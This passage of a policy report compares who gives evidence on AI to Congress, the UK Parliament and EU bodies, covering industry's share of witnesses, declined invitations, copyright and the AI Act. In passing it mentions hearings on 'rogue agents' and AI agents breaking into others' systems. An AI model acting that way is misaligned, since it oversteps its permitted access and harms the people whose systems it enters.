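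At a Senate Banking hearing in June 2026, industry's share of witnesses was an even poorer guide to support for deregulation. The four witnesses came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association; two think tanks, the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute; and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Industry's share was 25% by affiliation, but Legis1 (2026), a news service run by a seller of congressional data, judged that three of the four broadly favoured the Trump administration's light-touch approach and that Sarah Myers West of AI Now was the only critic.

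Congressional panels on AI have repeatedly had three witnesses on one side and one on the other. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the March hearing as tilted three to one toward industry. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, wanted more federal money for AI research and regional AI clusters, which few companies would oppose. The day before, the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the committee for formal safety standards, but in writing. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists a similar panel for 10 December 2026: two security companies, an industry coalition and AI Now. One would expect this split if the majority usually picks three witnesses and lets the minority pick one, although none of these lists shows who chose whom.

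#### Why automated counts go wrong

Databases compiled automatically from hearing records may provide better data, but for now they need checking by hand. POPVOX, a non-profit that works on modernising legislatures, runs a Senate Witness Explorer that takes names from the tables of contents of published hearings. Its page for the May 2025 hearing, POPVOX's *Winning the AI Race*, counts four witnesses but lists only three, leaving out Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave. Its page for the chatbot hearing, POPVOX's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, shows no witnesses, although there were five. A researcher who relied on the listed names for these two hearings would conclude that all the witnesses were from industry, when only four of the nine (44%) were.

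The error is worse than a random one because the people left out were mostly parents and campaigners. POPVOX tells users to treat the official record as the authority.

Another unofficial source, the Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses*, lists 3,569 people with their job titles, including OpenAI's head of jobs and certifications. It doesn't sort them by type of organisation, so someone would still have to do that and decide how to classify witnesses like Mitchell and Harris.

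### People who were asked and did not come

A witness list shows only who came, so it can understate a committee's interest in a company. The Banking hearing of June 2026 is an example. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had invited Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, to answer questions about the company's sales to China and export controls. Huang declined, according to Legis1. White reports that he later spent twelve hours answering questions from two House committees, but in a transcribed interview rather than a public hearing.

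Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. The short notice may fully explain his refusal. But a company that can meet legislators privately that often gives up little by missing a hearing, while the public loses its chance to hear the answers.

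In August 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed security incidents involving their models, House Democrats asked for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, alongside independent experts. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the request, which Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent in a letter to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. The Democrats wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat. Other letters contained questions for the companies to answer in writing.

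Casar could only ask, because Democrats, as the House minority, could neither call a hearing nor issue a subpoena. The minority's right to an extra day of witnesses applies only once a chair has called a hearing. Speaker Johnson could have pressed the committee chairs to act. He had already met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. On 29 September he joined President Trump at a White House lunch with Huang, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others. Afterwards Johnson promised further deliberation but no bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

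Two hearings that autumn, Hawley's and the December Oversight hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents, took up the subject of the letter. Both had independent experts, but neither had a witness from a company that develops frontier AI. At the December hearing, Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, called for answers about President Trump and Nvidia, according to her *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026). The only company on the panel, however, was Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber-security.

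Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so they will be inviting the witnesses from January 2027. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to regulate AI quickly and that one senator has proposed a special committee for it. Hickok and Rotenberg want the new majority to work through public hearings, unlike the closed forums that Chuck Schumer organised in 2023. That year, they asked Schumer to hear from people affected by badly designed AI systems.

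From January a Democratic chair could back an invitation with a subpoena, though in the Senate usually only if the committee's senior Republican agrees.

### Does industry dominate?

Critics have complained about industry's influence since the hearings began. In September 2023, an article republished as the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* warned that Congress was being too deferential to corporate power. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) objected to the guest list for Schumer's first closed forum, which included only three people it considered researchers, ethicists or advocates. One was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Counting a company founder in that group would have made the imbalance look smaller than it was.

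Critics make two separate claims. The first is that companies get too many seats. Their share was above Congress's usual 15% at Senate Commerce and across these hearings as a group, but not at Hawley's hearings or the Oversight hearing in December 2026. The 15% is an imperfect benchmark because it includes committees where officials fill most of the seats. Even a neutral chair might well exceed it for a technology that private companies mostly build, but nobody has worked out by how much.

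The other claim is that legislators go easy on the companies once they arrive. The May 2025 hearing gives it some support. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers there as "largely friendly and deferential". All four executives called for a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in a *Transcript* of the hearing, noted was a marked change of posture for Altman and some others. The panel included no other kind of witness who might have questioned the change. The deference crossed party lines. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of the need to "allow these people to do what they do best", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Leach found something similar under Blumenthal, where senators repeated hopeful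 claims from industry but dropped the qualifications.

The usual defence of calling company witnesses is that they know things nobody else does. Ban and colleagues head a section of their book "Members of Congress Are Politicians, Not Experts", and the gap in expertise is especially wide on AI. Only the developer knows exactly how it trained a model, what an unreleased model can do, or which safeguard failed when an agent broke into someone else's system. In the letter, Casar asks for chief executives on the same assumption, that they are the people who could explain the incidents. A panel with several AI executives might therefore reflect industry influence or a committee's determination to hold companies to account, and counting witnesses doesn't show which.

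This defence is sound, but it covers few of the industry witnesses who have appeared. It justifies calling Altman to explain an OpenAI incident, but does less to justify the May 2025 panel, which Cruz convened to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Executives can describe a chip shortage from direct knowledge. But whether Congress should regulate AI lightly is a political judgement, on which they have a large financial interest and no special authority.

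Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, disputed the defence more directly in a post that The Daily Beast quoted. She suspected that many in government "falsely assume" that academics and advocates know the technology less well. Several of Blumenthal's witnesses knew it well. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known researchers in the field, and the last panel included former employees of OpenAI and Google. Much of what a legislator needs to know isn't technical, and a developer's chief scientist is unlikely to be the best witness on legal questions. Ohm, for example, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors have to prove intent, a requirement that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

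Raji's argument also has a limit, because former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field and outside researchers see only what companies let them see. Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require evaluations during development and while companies use models internally, and Plummer asked for laws to guarantee evaluators the access they need. Both requests imply that outsiders cannot yet find out for themselves. Until they can, committees will need company witnesses for some questions and someone able to check the answers. Hawley's hearing would have had both if Altman had come, since METR and Apollo Research were already on the panel. None of the six hearings in the tally had a frontier developer and an independent evaluator on the same panel.

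## Who has given evidence on AI to the UK Parliament?

On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned frontier developers and people able to challenge their answers in the same hearing. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, appeared last. OpenAI took part two weeks after its chief executive declined Hawley's invitation.

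Earlier British inquiries into AI heard witnesses over several months, and a company and its critics often spoke on different days. They also heard from many more officials than the American panels did, which is normal in the UK Parliament.

### Who committees usually hear

Geddes recorded all 3,225 witnesses who appeared before 24 Commons select committees between May 2013 and May 2014. Civil servants and other public-sector staff made up 36.8% of them, and ministers another 8.0%. Higher education supplied 8.1%. Only 13 people (0.4%) spoke as members of the public or users of a service. Women made up 24.6% of all witnesses and 11.7% of those from private companies. Of the witnesses from outside government and the public sector, 47.1% came from London.

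Geddes gives four reasons why committees rely on familiar names. Members care most about balancing political views, so a panel with one witness for a policy and one against may satisfy them even if both are men from London. Staff want hearings to run smoothly, which favours people who have already shown they can talk to MPs. Committees that follow the news work at short notice, and someone who lives nearby and is known in policy circles is easier to book. Finally, some witnesses can't be replaced. Only the responsible minister can answer for a policy, and if most of an industry's senior executives are men, most of its witnesses probably will be too.

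Clerks' contacts reinforce this. Geddes's *What does ‘evidence’ mean to MPs and officials* describes networks that staff maintain partly by word of mouth, with academics recommending their colleagues. AI was still new to Parliament in 2023, so a few early recommendations could have strongly influenced who gave evidence.

Committees have since become more interested in other kinds of witness. For a later project, Geddes interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials, and PSA Parliaments' *Evidence use by parliamentary committees* summarises the results. Members increasingly valued "lived experience" and wanted witnesses to reflect the make-up of society. But they often sought that experience through surveys and focus groups, and Geddes found little clarity about how committees should use it as evidence.

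### Three inquiries into AI

Three committees have examined AI at length. The Commons science committee's inquiry into AI governance ran from October 2022 to May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. In late 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, began its AI inquiry in July 2025 and reported in September 2026.

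The table groups their witnesses by the same rule as those on the American panels, counting anyone with two affiliations under the first. The baseline column shows Geddes's figures regrouped to match, mainly by moving trade associations from non-profits to industry.

| Type of witness | Commons select committees, 2013–14 | Commons science, 2023 | Lords communications, 2023 | Human rights, 2025–26 |
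|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17% | 8 (24%) | 19 (46%) | 5 (25%) |
| Academic | 8% | 9 (27%) | 9 (22%) | 2 (10%) |
| Civil society | 23% | 3 (9%) | 2 (5%) | 6 (30%) |
| Government | 48% | 11 (33%) | 9 (22%) | 4 (20%) |
| Other | 3% | 2 (6%) | 2 (5%) | 3 (15%) |
| **Total** | **3,225** | **33** | **41** | **20** |

"Other" includes lawyers in private practice, a schoolteacher, a broadcaster and the head of Digital Catapult, a publicly backed technology centre. Staff of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, count as academics. The Lords figures come from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which lists every witness.

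The human rights column is less complete. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists ten witnesses from January and February 2026. The other ten appear in transcripts from 2025, such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), and in posts that the committee's then chair, Alton, collected in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025). The inquiry held ten sessions in all, so a few more people probably spoke.

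Industry's share was above the baseline in all three inquiries, but only the Lords inquiry came close to the roughly 50% seen on the American panels. The Lords also heard from more of the important AI companies. At least seven of their 19 industry witnesses worked for developers of large models, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, compared with two of twelve in the congressional tally.

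Academics' share grew even more in relative terms, roughly tripling at the two inquiries held in 2023, while civil society's fell to less than half its usual level. Six of the nine academics at the Commons committee came from Oxford, Cambridge or University College London. Committees may have invited so many academics because few campaign groups specialised in AI at the time, although several that did were not invited. This balance was not inevitable, since the human rights committee heard from Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the legal charity JUSTICE, as one would expect from its remit.

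None of the 94 witness places in the three inquiries went to someone invited because AI had harmed them or their family. The witness lists did not reflect the interest in lived experience that Geddes found, although members may have heard such accounts in other ways.

Despite the high industry share in the Lords, the committee's report did not simply follow industry's wishes. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) notes that the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the rules meant to restrain it. The committee also argued that ministers had focused too narrowly on AI safety and should do more to boost opportunities, a change that many of the companies would have welcomed. The report therefore offers support for opposite accounts of industry's influence.

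#### Familiar organisations

Few witnesses appeared more than once, as 88 different people filled the 94 places. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, spoke to all three committees. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, spoke to both committees in 2023. In April 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Hall opened another inquiry alongside Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, whom the Lords had also heard.

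Organisations reappeared across the inquiries more than individuals did. Google (including DeepMind), Microsoft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office each had a witness at all three. For the regulators, this fits Geddes's fourth reason, because no one else could answer for their work. It fits Google and Microsoft less well when the question is what the law should be, because plenty of other people have views on that.

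Women made up a larger share of witnesses than in Geddes's data. Judging by names and titles, they were 42% of witnesses at the Commons inquiry and 29% in the Lords. In the Lords, only three of the 19 industry witnesses were women, compared with nine of the other 22, so most of the shortfall from an equal split was among industry witnesses.

#### Ministers speak last

The order of witnesses also mattered. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard 24 people before publishing its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023). Only two of them worked for public bodies, the Metropolitan Police and the National Physical Laboratory. All nine people it heard afterwards were regulators, officials or ministers. The Lords and human rights inquiries also heard from the minister last.

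This gives outsiders a chance to set the questions the government has to answer. It also means that a witness count taken halfway through a British inquiry overstates the share of outsiders. For the same reason, the Commons committee first recommended an AI bill before it had questioned the minister who would have had to introduce one.

### Who wrote and who spoke

Comparing an inquiry's written submissions with its witness list shows which of the groups that sent evidence also got to speak. The two differ most for the creative industries. The Lords list 119 written submissions, of which 28 (24%) came from publishers, news organisations and bodies representing creators or other copyright owners. Two of the 41 people who spoke (5%) came from such organisations: Dan Conway of the Publishers Association and Richard Mollet of RELX, an information company. The Society of Authors, the Writers'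 Guild and the National Union of Journalists sent evidence but did not speak.

Part of the gap is easy to defend, because many of these groups had similar complaints and a committee does not need to hear all 28 to understand them. But the Lords chose to hear about copyright from Conway and Mollet, who represent publishers. A freelance illustrator or a session musician might have stressed different problems.

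The committee also sought out speakers who had not submitted written evidence. It marks 20 of its 41 speakers as having submitted none themselves, including Hall, Lawrence and Stuart Russell, although the employers of at least two of the 20 had done so. At the Commons inquiry, the civil-liberties group Liberty, Big Brother Watch, the Public Law Project, the consumer group Which? and the Trades Union Congress all submitted written evidence but did not speak. Pupils 2 Parliament also sent a submission. Equity, the performers' union, was the only union to speak.

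Staff read written evidence closely, but MPs often do not. Several MPs told Geddes that they could not find time to read hundreds of submissions and relied on the hearings. A submission can still reach the final report through the clerks who draft it, and the Commons committee's interim report quotes written evidence from Google and RELX alongside its oral witnesses. OpenAI told the Lords committee in writing that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This was one of the most widely reported statements to the Lords, although OpenAI did not give oral evidence.

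A count of witnesses and submissions misses some contributors. In December 2023 members of the Lords committee visited Google, University College London and the London offices of Intuit, an American software company. The human rights committee had a specialist adviser, Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham, who probably had more opportunity to shape the report than a witness who answered questions for an hour.

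### From copyright hearings to the Data (Use and Access) Act

Copyright is the best British test of whether witnesses can change the law, because their argument moved from committee hearings to a bill that became an Act. Developers train models on huge collections of text, images and music, often without asking or paying the creators. Both 2023 inquiries held a session on this.

In May 2023 the Commons committee heard from Equity, the trade body UK Music, a lawyer at DLA Piper, and Hayleigh Bosher, an expert on copyright law at Brunel University. The Lords also heard from Bosher that autumn, along with Conway, Mollet and a lawyer at Clifford Chance. Neither session included an AI developer, so no developer was there to contest what the rights holders said. The committees questioned Google and Microsoft on other days, and the Lords also heard from Meta.

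Both committees then took the rights holders' concerns seriously. The Lords committee devoted a chapter of its February 2024 report to copyright and called for better licensing and ways for owners to assert their rights. After the government responded, the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, wrote back that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating", according to Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs*. The Commons committee went further in May 2024. It expected a settlement to include payment for past infringements and a licensing framework, and wanted the government to enforce one if the two sides could not agree.

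Up to this point, the result fits the theory that witnesses matter. But in December 2024 the new Labour government proposed nearly the opposite. Its preferred option was to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out.

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, proposed amendments to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The bill mostly concerned data sharing, digital identity and data protection. In January 2025 peers backed an early version of the amendments by 145 votes to 126, and the Commons took it out. In May and June peers repeatedly voted for a transparency duty, once by 287 to 118, and each time the government's majority in the Commons removed it.

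More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, joined the campaign in February 2025 by putting their names to an album of near-silent recordings. In May, over 400 people from the arts, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter urging the prime minister to accept Kidron's amendment. They relied mainly on letters, recordings and interviews, whereas a committee in Congress might have invited one of them to testify. The bill had started in the Lords, so there was no obvious Commons hearing for them to attend.

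The peers eventually gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the transparency duty. The requirements that replaced it apply to the government, not to developers. Within nine months, the government must produce an assessment of the economic impact of its copyright options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in developing AI, including transparency and licensing. It also had to give Parliament a progress statement within six months.

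The creative industries had persuaded two select committees and a large majority of those voting in the Lords, and had secured two government papers. The government probably produced the papers more because of the votes and the campaign than because of anything a witness had said in 2023. Testimony may have helped peers understand the issue, but the same arguments reached them through lobbying and the newspapers, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

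In March 2026, days before the government's papers were due, the Lords committee published another report on AI and copyright. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) summarises the committee's argument that copyright law was not out of date, and that the danger to creators came from widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency. The committee had by then been pressing similar points for two years.

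The same Act makes it an offence to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. In May 2024 the Commons science committee had asked the next government to pass such a law if the existing government's bill ran out of time, which it did. This is little evidence that witnesses influenced the law, because ministers had already proposed the offence and none of the committee's 33 witnesses spoke for victims of deepfakes. Some of the committee's members had instead attended an event in Parliament about a survey by *Glamour* magazine and the domestic-abuse charity Refuge.

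### Calls for an AI bill

Governments are more likely to accept committee recommendations for small changes than for large ones. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell (2013), as reported by Geddes, found that ministers accepted 40% of recommendations overall, including 55% of those for small changes, 31% for medium ones and 14% for large ones. These figures may overstate the committees' power, since a minister can accept advice to do something already planned. A new AI law with its own regulator would be a large change.

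The Commons science committee began by calling, in August 2023, for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill", which might do little more than require existing regulators to have due regard to the government's principles for AI. Its industry witnesses had not asked for this. Jen Gennai of Google favoured a principles-based approach, and Hugh Milward of Microsoft called the EU's planned law "a model of how not to do it". The committee's main argument was that, with an election coming, a delay could leave Britain without a law until late 2025, by which time the EU's rules might have become the standard.

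The idea for the duty came from the government's white paper, so this recommendation owed more to ministers than to any witness. The government still did not introduce the bill.

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By October 2025 the promised consultation had been delayed, and a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the bill's expected scope was too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The committee's final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), went much further, calling for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In its reply of 20 November 2026, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

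Two days before that reply came out, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), based partly on the October hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. It cites witnesses' answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 to support its statement that frontier AI is advancing faster than the country's ability to manage the risks. These answers probably came from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, because they spoke first at the hearing that opened the inquiry.

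Testimony had much less chance to shape the only AI legislation the government was then pursuing. In October, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The day after the first hearing, the committee was already planning to assess the protections proposed for that bill. The witnesses could still influence amendments, but they can hardly have prompted the proposal.

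On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees. He accepted that the cyber-security bill did not fully deal with AI but indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI law. The government hopes to reach that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no date for an AI bill. Rishi Sunak gave the same committee a similar answer in July 2023, saying ministers could probably do a lot on AI safety without legislation.

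## Who has spoken on AI before the European Parliament and other EU bodies?

The European Union has the kind of general AI law that British governments keep putting off. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) heard dozens of experts on AI before and while they worked on it. They amended it in 2026. The Parliament settles the final wording with national governments in private, which makes it harder to trace testimony into the law.

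### What the Parliament's hearings are like

In *Between Cheap Talk and Epistocracy*, Coen and Katsaitis (2018) studied everyone who took part in the hearings of three committees between 2009 and 2014. They start from three purposes a hearing can serve. An epistemic hearing lets members learn from people who know the subject, as Krehbiel would expect. A hearing can also widen public participation, which is closer to what Habermas had in mind. Finally, a coordinative hearing brings in the organisations that represent the main interests so that the committee can see where they stand. American committees seem to want something similar when they call trade associations to a hearing on a bill.

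The hearings served partly to coordinate and partly to gather expert knowledge. A core of "gatekeepers" at the top represented the dominant constituencies. Research organisations had special access as experts who made debates less political. A calmer debate can help a committee, but a professor on the panel can also make a political choice look technical.

Bruyndonckx, in *Knowledge Use in the European Parliament's Health Policy*, studied the 2019 to 2024 Parliament's work on COVID-19 and cancer. In the preliminary results, 23% of hearing witnesses came from non-profits and 22% from the private sector. More than a fifth were from Belgium, and about two-thirds were men. Non-profits and researchers were most prominent on cancer, while companies and governments were most prominent on COVID-19.

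Bruyndonckx also checked the sources behind the written studies the Parliament produces for its members. A third of the sources were in-house and 31% were outside research organisations. MEPs may therefore get much of their academic advice in writing, which a count of speakers would miss.

A hearing in May 2021 covered both AI and cancer. In the draft programme (European Parliament, 2021), the panel on technical and ethical standards consisted of the chief data officer of the Institut Curie, a French cancer centre, and a policy officer from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups. The panel included no company, which fits the pattern for hearings on cancer.

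### The special committee on AI

In June 2020 the Parliament set up a special committee on AI with 34 full members, chaired by Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. It was asked to analyse the effect of AI on the EU economy and propose common goals, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022). The committee could not amend laws, but its members could do so elsewhere. Tudorache and another member, Brando Benifei, became the two lead rapporteurs on the AI Act.

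The table sorts 45 speakers at six of the committee's 2021 meetings by the same rule used for the American and British witnesses. The January meeting consisted of two expert panels rather than a formal public hearing.

| Date | Subject | Industry | Academic | Civil society | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Climate and environment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 April | Democracy and disinformation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
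| 25 May | Work and skills | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 June | Farming and food | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 September | Data strategy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 November | Bias | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7 (16%)** | **16 (36%)** | **11 (24%)** | **7 (16%)** | **4 (9%)** |

"Government" includes officials of EU and international bodies. "Other" covers a journalist, an AI ethicist with no listed employer, and the heads of two small ventures that are hard to classify.

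Industry's share was about the same as at congressional hearings on all subjects, and less than a third of its share in the tally of recent American AI hearings. Some of the classifications are debatable. Cathleen Berger, who appears in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021), worked for Mozilla, a company owned by a non-profit. Juan Francisco Delgado, a speaker on farming, ran an innovation foundation but also belonged to an investors' forum, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Audition publique conjointe AIDA-AGRI du 14 juin 2021* (2021). Industry's share is 13% if none of the doubtful cases count as industry and 24% if all of them do, which is still at most half of its share in the American AI hearings.

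The date explains some of the difference. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and MEPs were exploring AI as a subject rather than questioning the few companies that now dominate it. None of the 45 came from OpenAI or Google. The European Parliament's *Protokoll, AIDA-INGE-utskottens offentliga utfrågning* (2021) also lists no speaker from a social media company at the April session, although one of its two panels was about disinformation.

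The way the Parliament chooses speakers may also matter, since the political groups negotiate over the list. Four of the six meetings put a company or trade association on the same panel as a civil-society speaker, while only two of the six hearings in the congressional tally clearly had both. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021) lists Microsoft alongside the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data, on the data strategy panel. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021) lists BSA, the software trade association that also testified in Washington in December 2023, on the bias panel with the digital-rights group Access Now and Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left Google a year before the meeting after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

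Judging by names and titles, 20 of the 45 speakers (44%) were women, a larger share than in Bruyndonckx's health hearings.

The committee also heard from companies in other settings, including IBM and the start-up Pasqal at a joint session on quantum computing, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 23 avril 2021* (2021). Adding that session's five speakers would raise industry's share to 18%. A workshop in June 2021, the European Parliament's *AI Industry showcase* (2021), began with a fifteen-minute slot for Bosch. Counting other sessions would change the figures in different ways. Two legal scholars discussed models of AI regulation in January 2021, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2021). The European Parliament's *AIDA-ECON Public Hearing on AI and Financial Services* (2021) announced speakers from the Commission, the European Central Bank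 and financial regulators, as well as from business and civil society.

#### When one political group chooses

None of the 45 speakers represented a trade union, even at the hearing on work. Unions had been more visible at a webinar on AI and labour held by the centre-left Socialists and Democrats in March 2021. Its programme lists officials from two European trade union federations, ETUC and UNI Europa, and no company representatives on either panel (S&D Group, 2021).

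Three other people from that webinar also appear in the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 maj 2021* (2021), the minutes of the hearing on work: Catelijne Muller of the Dutch non-profit ALLAI, the author Ivana Bartoletti and the law professor Valerio De Stefano. The group may have tried out speakers at its own event and then suggested the ones that other groups would accept. Or few people in Brussels may have known much about AI and work in 2021, so any organiser would have invited the same ones.

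The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) holds its own events. The first panel in the EPP Group's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the programme for a hearing that July, consisted of Siemens, the start-up lobby France Digitale and a trade association for automotive data. An EPP panel in April 2022 was more mixed, with two industry bodies, a scholar from the think tank Carnegie Europe, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Both parties' events fit the idea that bargaining between groups evens out the committees' panels, but three events are too few to prove it.

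These events are also easy to miscount. BSA's notice about its part in the 2022 event, *EU* (2022), has "European Parliament Public Hearing" in its heading, but only one group convened the event.

### Hearings on the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament tends to begin with the Commission, whose officials wrote the proposal, whereas British committees usually question the minister last. The internal market and civil liberties committees, which led on the AI Act, began their joint work by meeting Commission representatives on 25 January 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The committees heard outside experts on 21 March. MEPs debated the text straight after the experts' speeches, as Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to strike a balance on definition of artificial intelligence* reports, while the industry committee discussed it in a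 separate meeting the same day.

ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* names four of the experts: Muller; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also led the Future of Life Institute; Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS; and Stuart Russell. Two were academics and two came from civil society, but others also spoke, so we can't calculate each group's share of the speakers from these names. Some experts address more than one legislature. Russell later testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee and to the Lords.

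In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. MEPs again heard from the Commission first. On 3 December Renate Nikolay, a deputy head of its technology department, appeared before the internal market committee and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen before the industry committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification 'omnibus'*.

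The civil liberties committee held its hearing on the Digital Omnibus on 26 January 2026. The witnesses Andrews mentions in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* came from the Commission's consumer and technology departments. MEPs asked them about the influence of lobbying by large American technology companies.

A month later, the internal market committee heard a presentation of a study that identified issues for MEPs to examine and overlaps between the EU's digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* page. Bruyndonckx found that this written route relies heavily on researchers.

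### Experts who advised the Commission

The Commission had sought its own advice before it drafted the AI Act, appointing 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. They came from companies such as Google and IBM, from universities, and from civil-society bodies including Access Now and BEUC. Muller was also a member. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that it had only four ethicists and that industry was the largest presence. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and objected that the group's final guidelines had dropped the term and softened the content.

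The group influenced the law more clearly than any hearing did. The Act's preamble names the group and lists the seven principles from its guidelines, though those principles are not binding. Although the group was industry-heavy, the Act still bans some practices, including social scoring, which Metzinger had wanted among the red lines.

Industry had a different role in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. Close to 1,000 participants commented on drafts in 2024 and 2025, but thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote them, none of whom worked for a company that developed such models. Yoshua Bengio, another of Blumenthal's witnesses, chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks.

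Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in 2025 that this gave large companies privileged access. There is a practical case for such meetings, because developers know which tests they can run and would have to follow the code. But other participants could not hear or answer what the companies said. Counting only the chairs would put industry's share at zero and badly understate its opportunity to influence the text.

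### How general-purpose models came under the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. Software for sorting job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk. A model that could sort applicants, write poems and answer medical questions did not fit this scheme well. In November 2021, a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, left such general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them for a purpose the Act covered.

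According to ALLAI, Muller warned MEPs at the hearing in March 2022 about exclusions for general-purpose AI, high-risk systems already in use, and AI in research and development. The final Act does regulate general-purpose models, requiring their developers to document them and publish a summary of the training data, with further duties for the most powerful models.

Two things count against crediting the hearing with the change, although the warning came first and the law moved in the direction Muller wanted. The Council added some duties for general-purpose systems to its own position in December 2022, before the Parliament had agreed on one, and it holds no public hearings with experts, so its members must have come across the argument elsewhere. ChatGPT had also appeared in November 2022, and by the time the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, MEPs hardly needed an expert to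 tell them that such models mattered.

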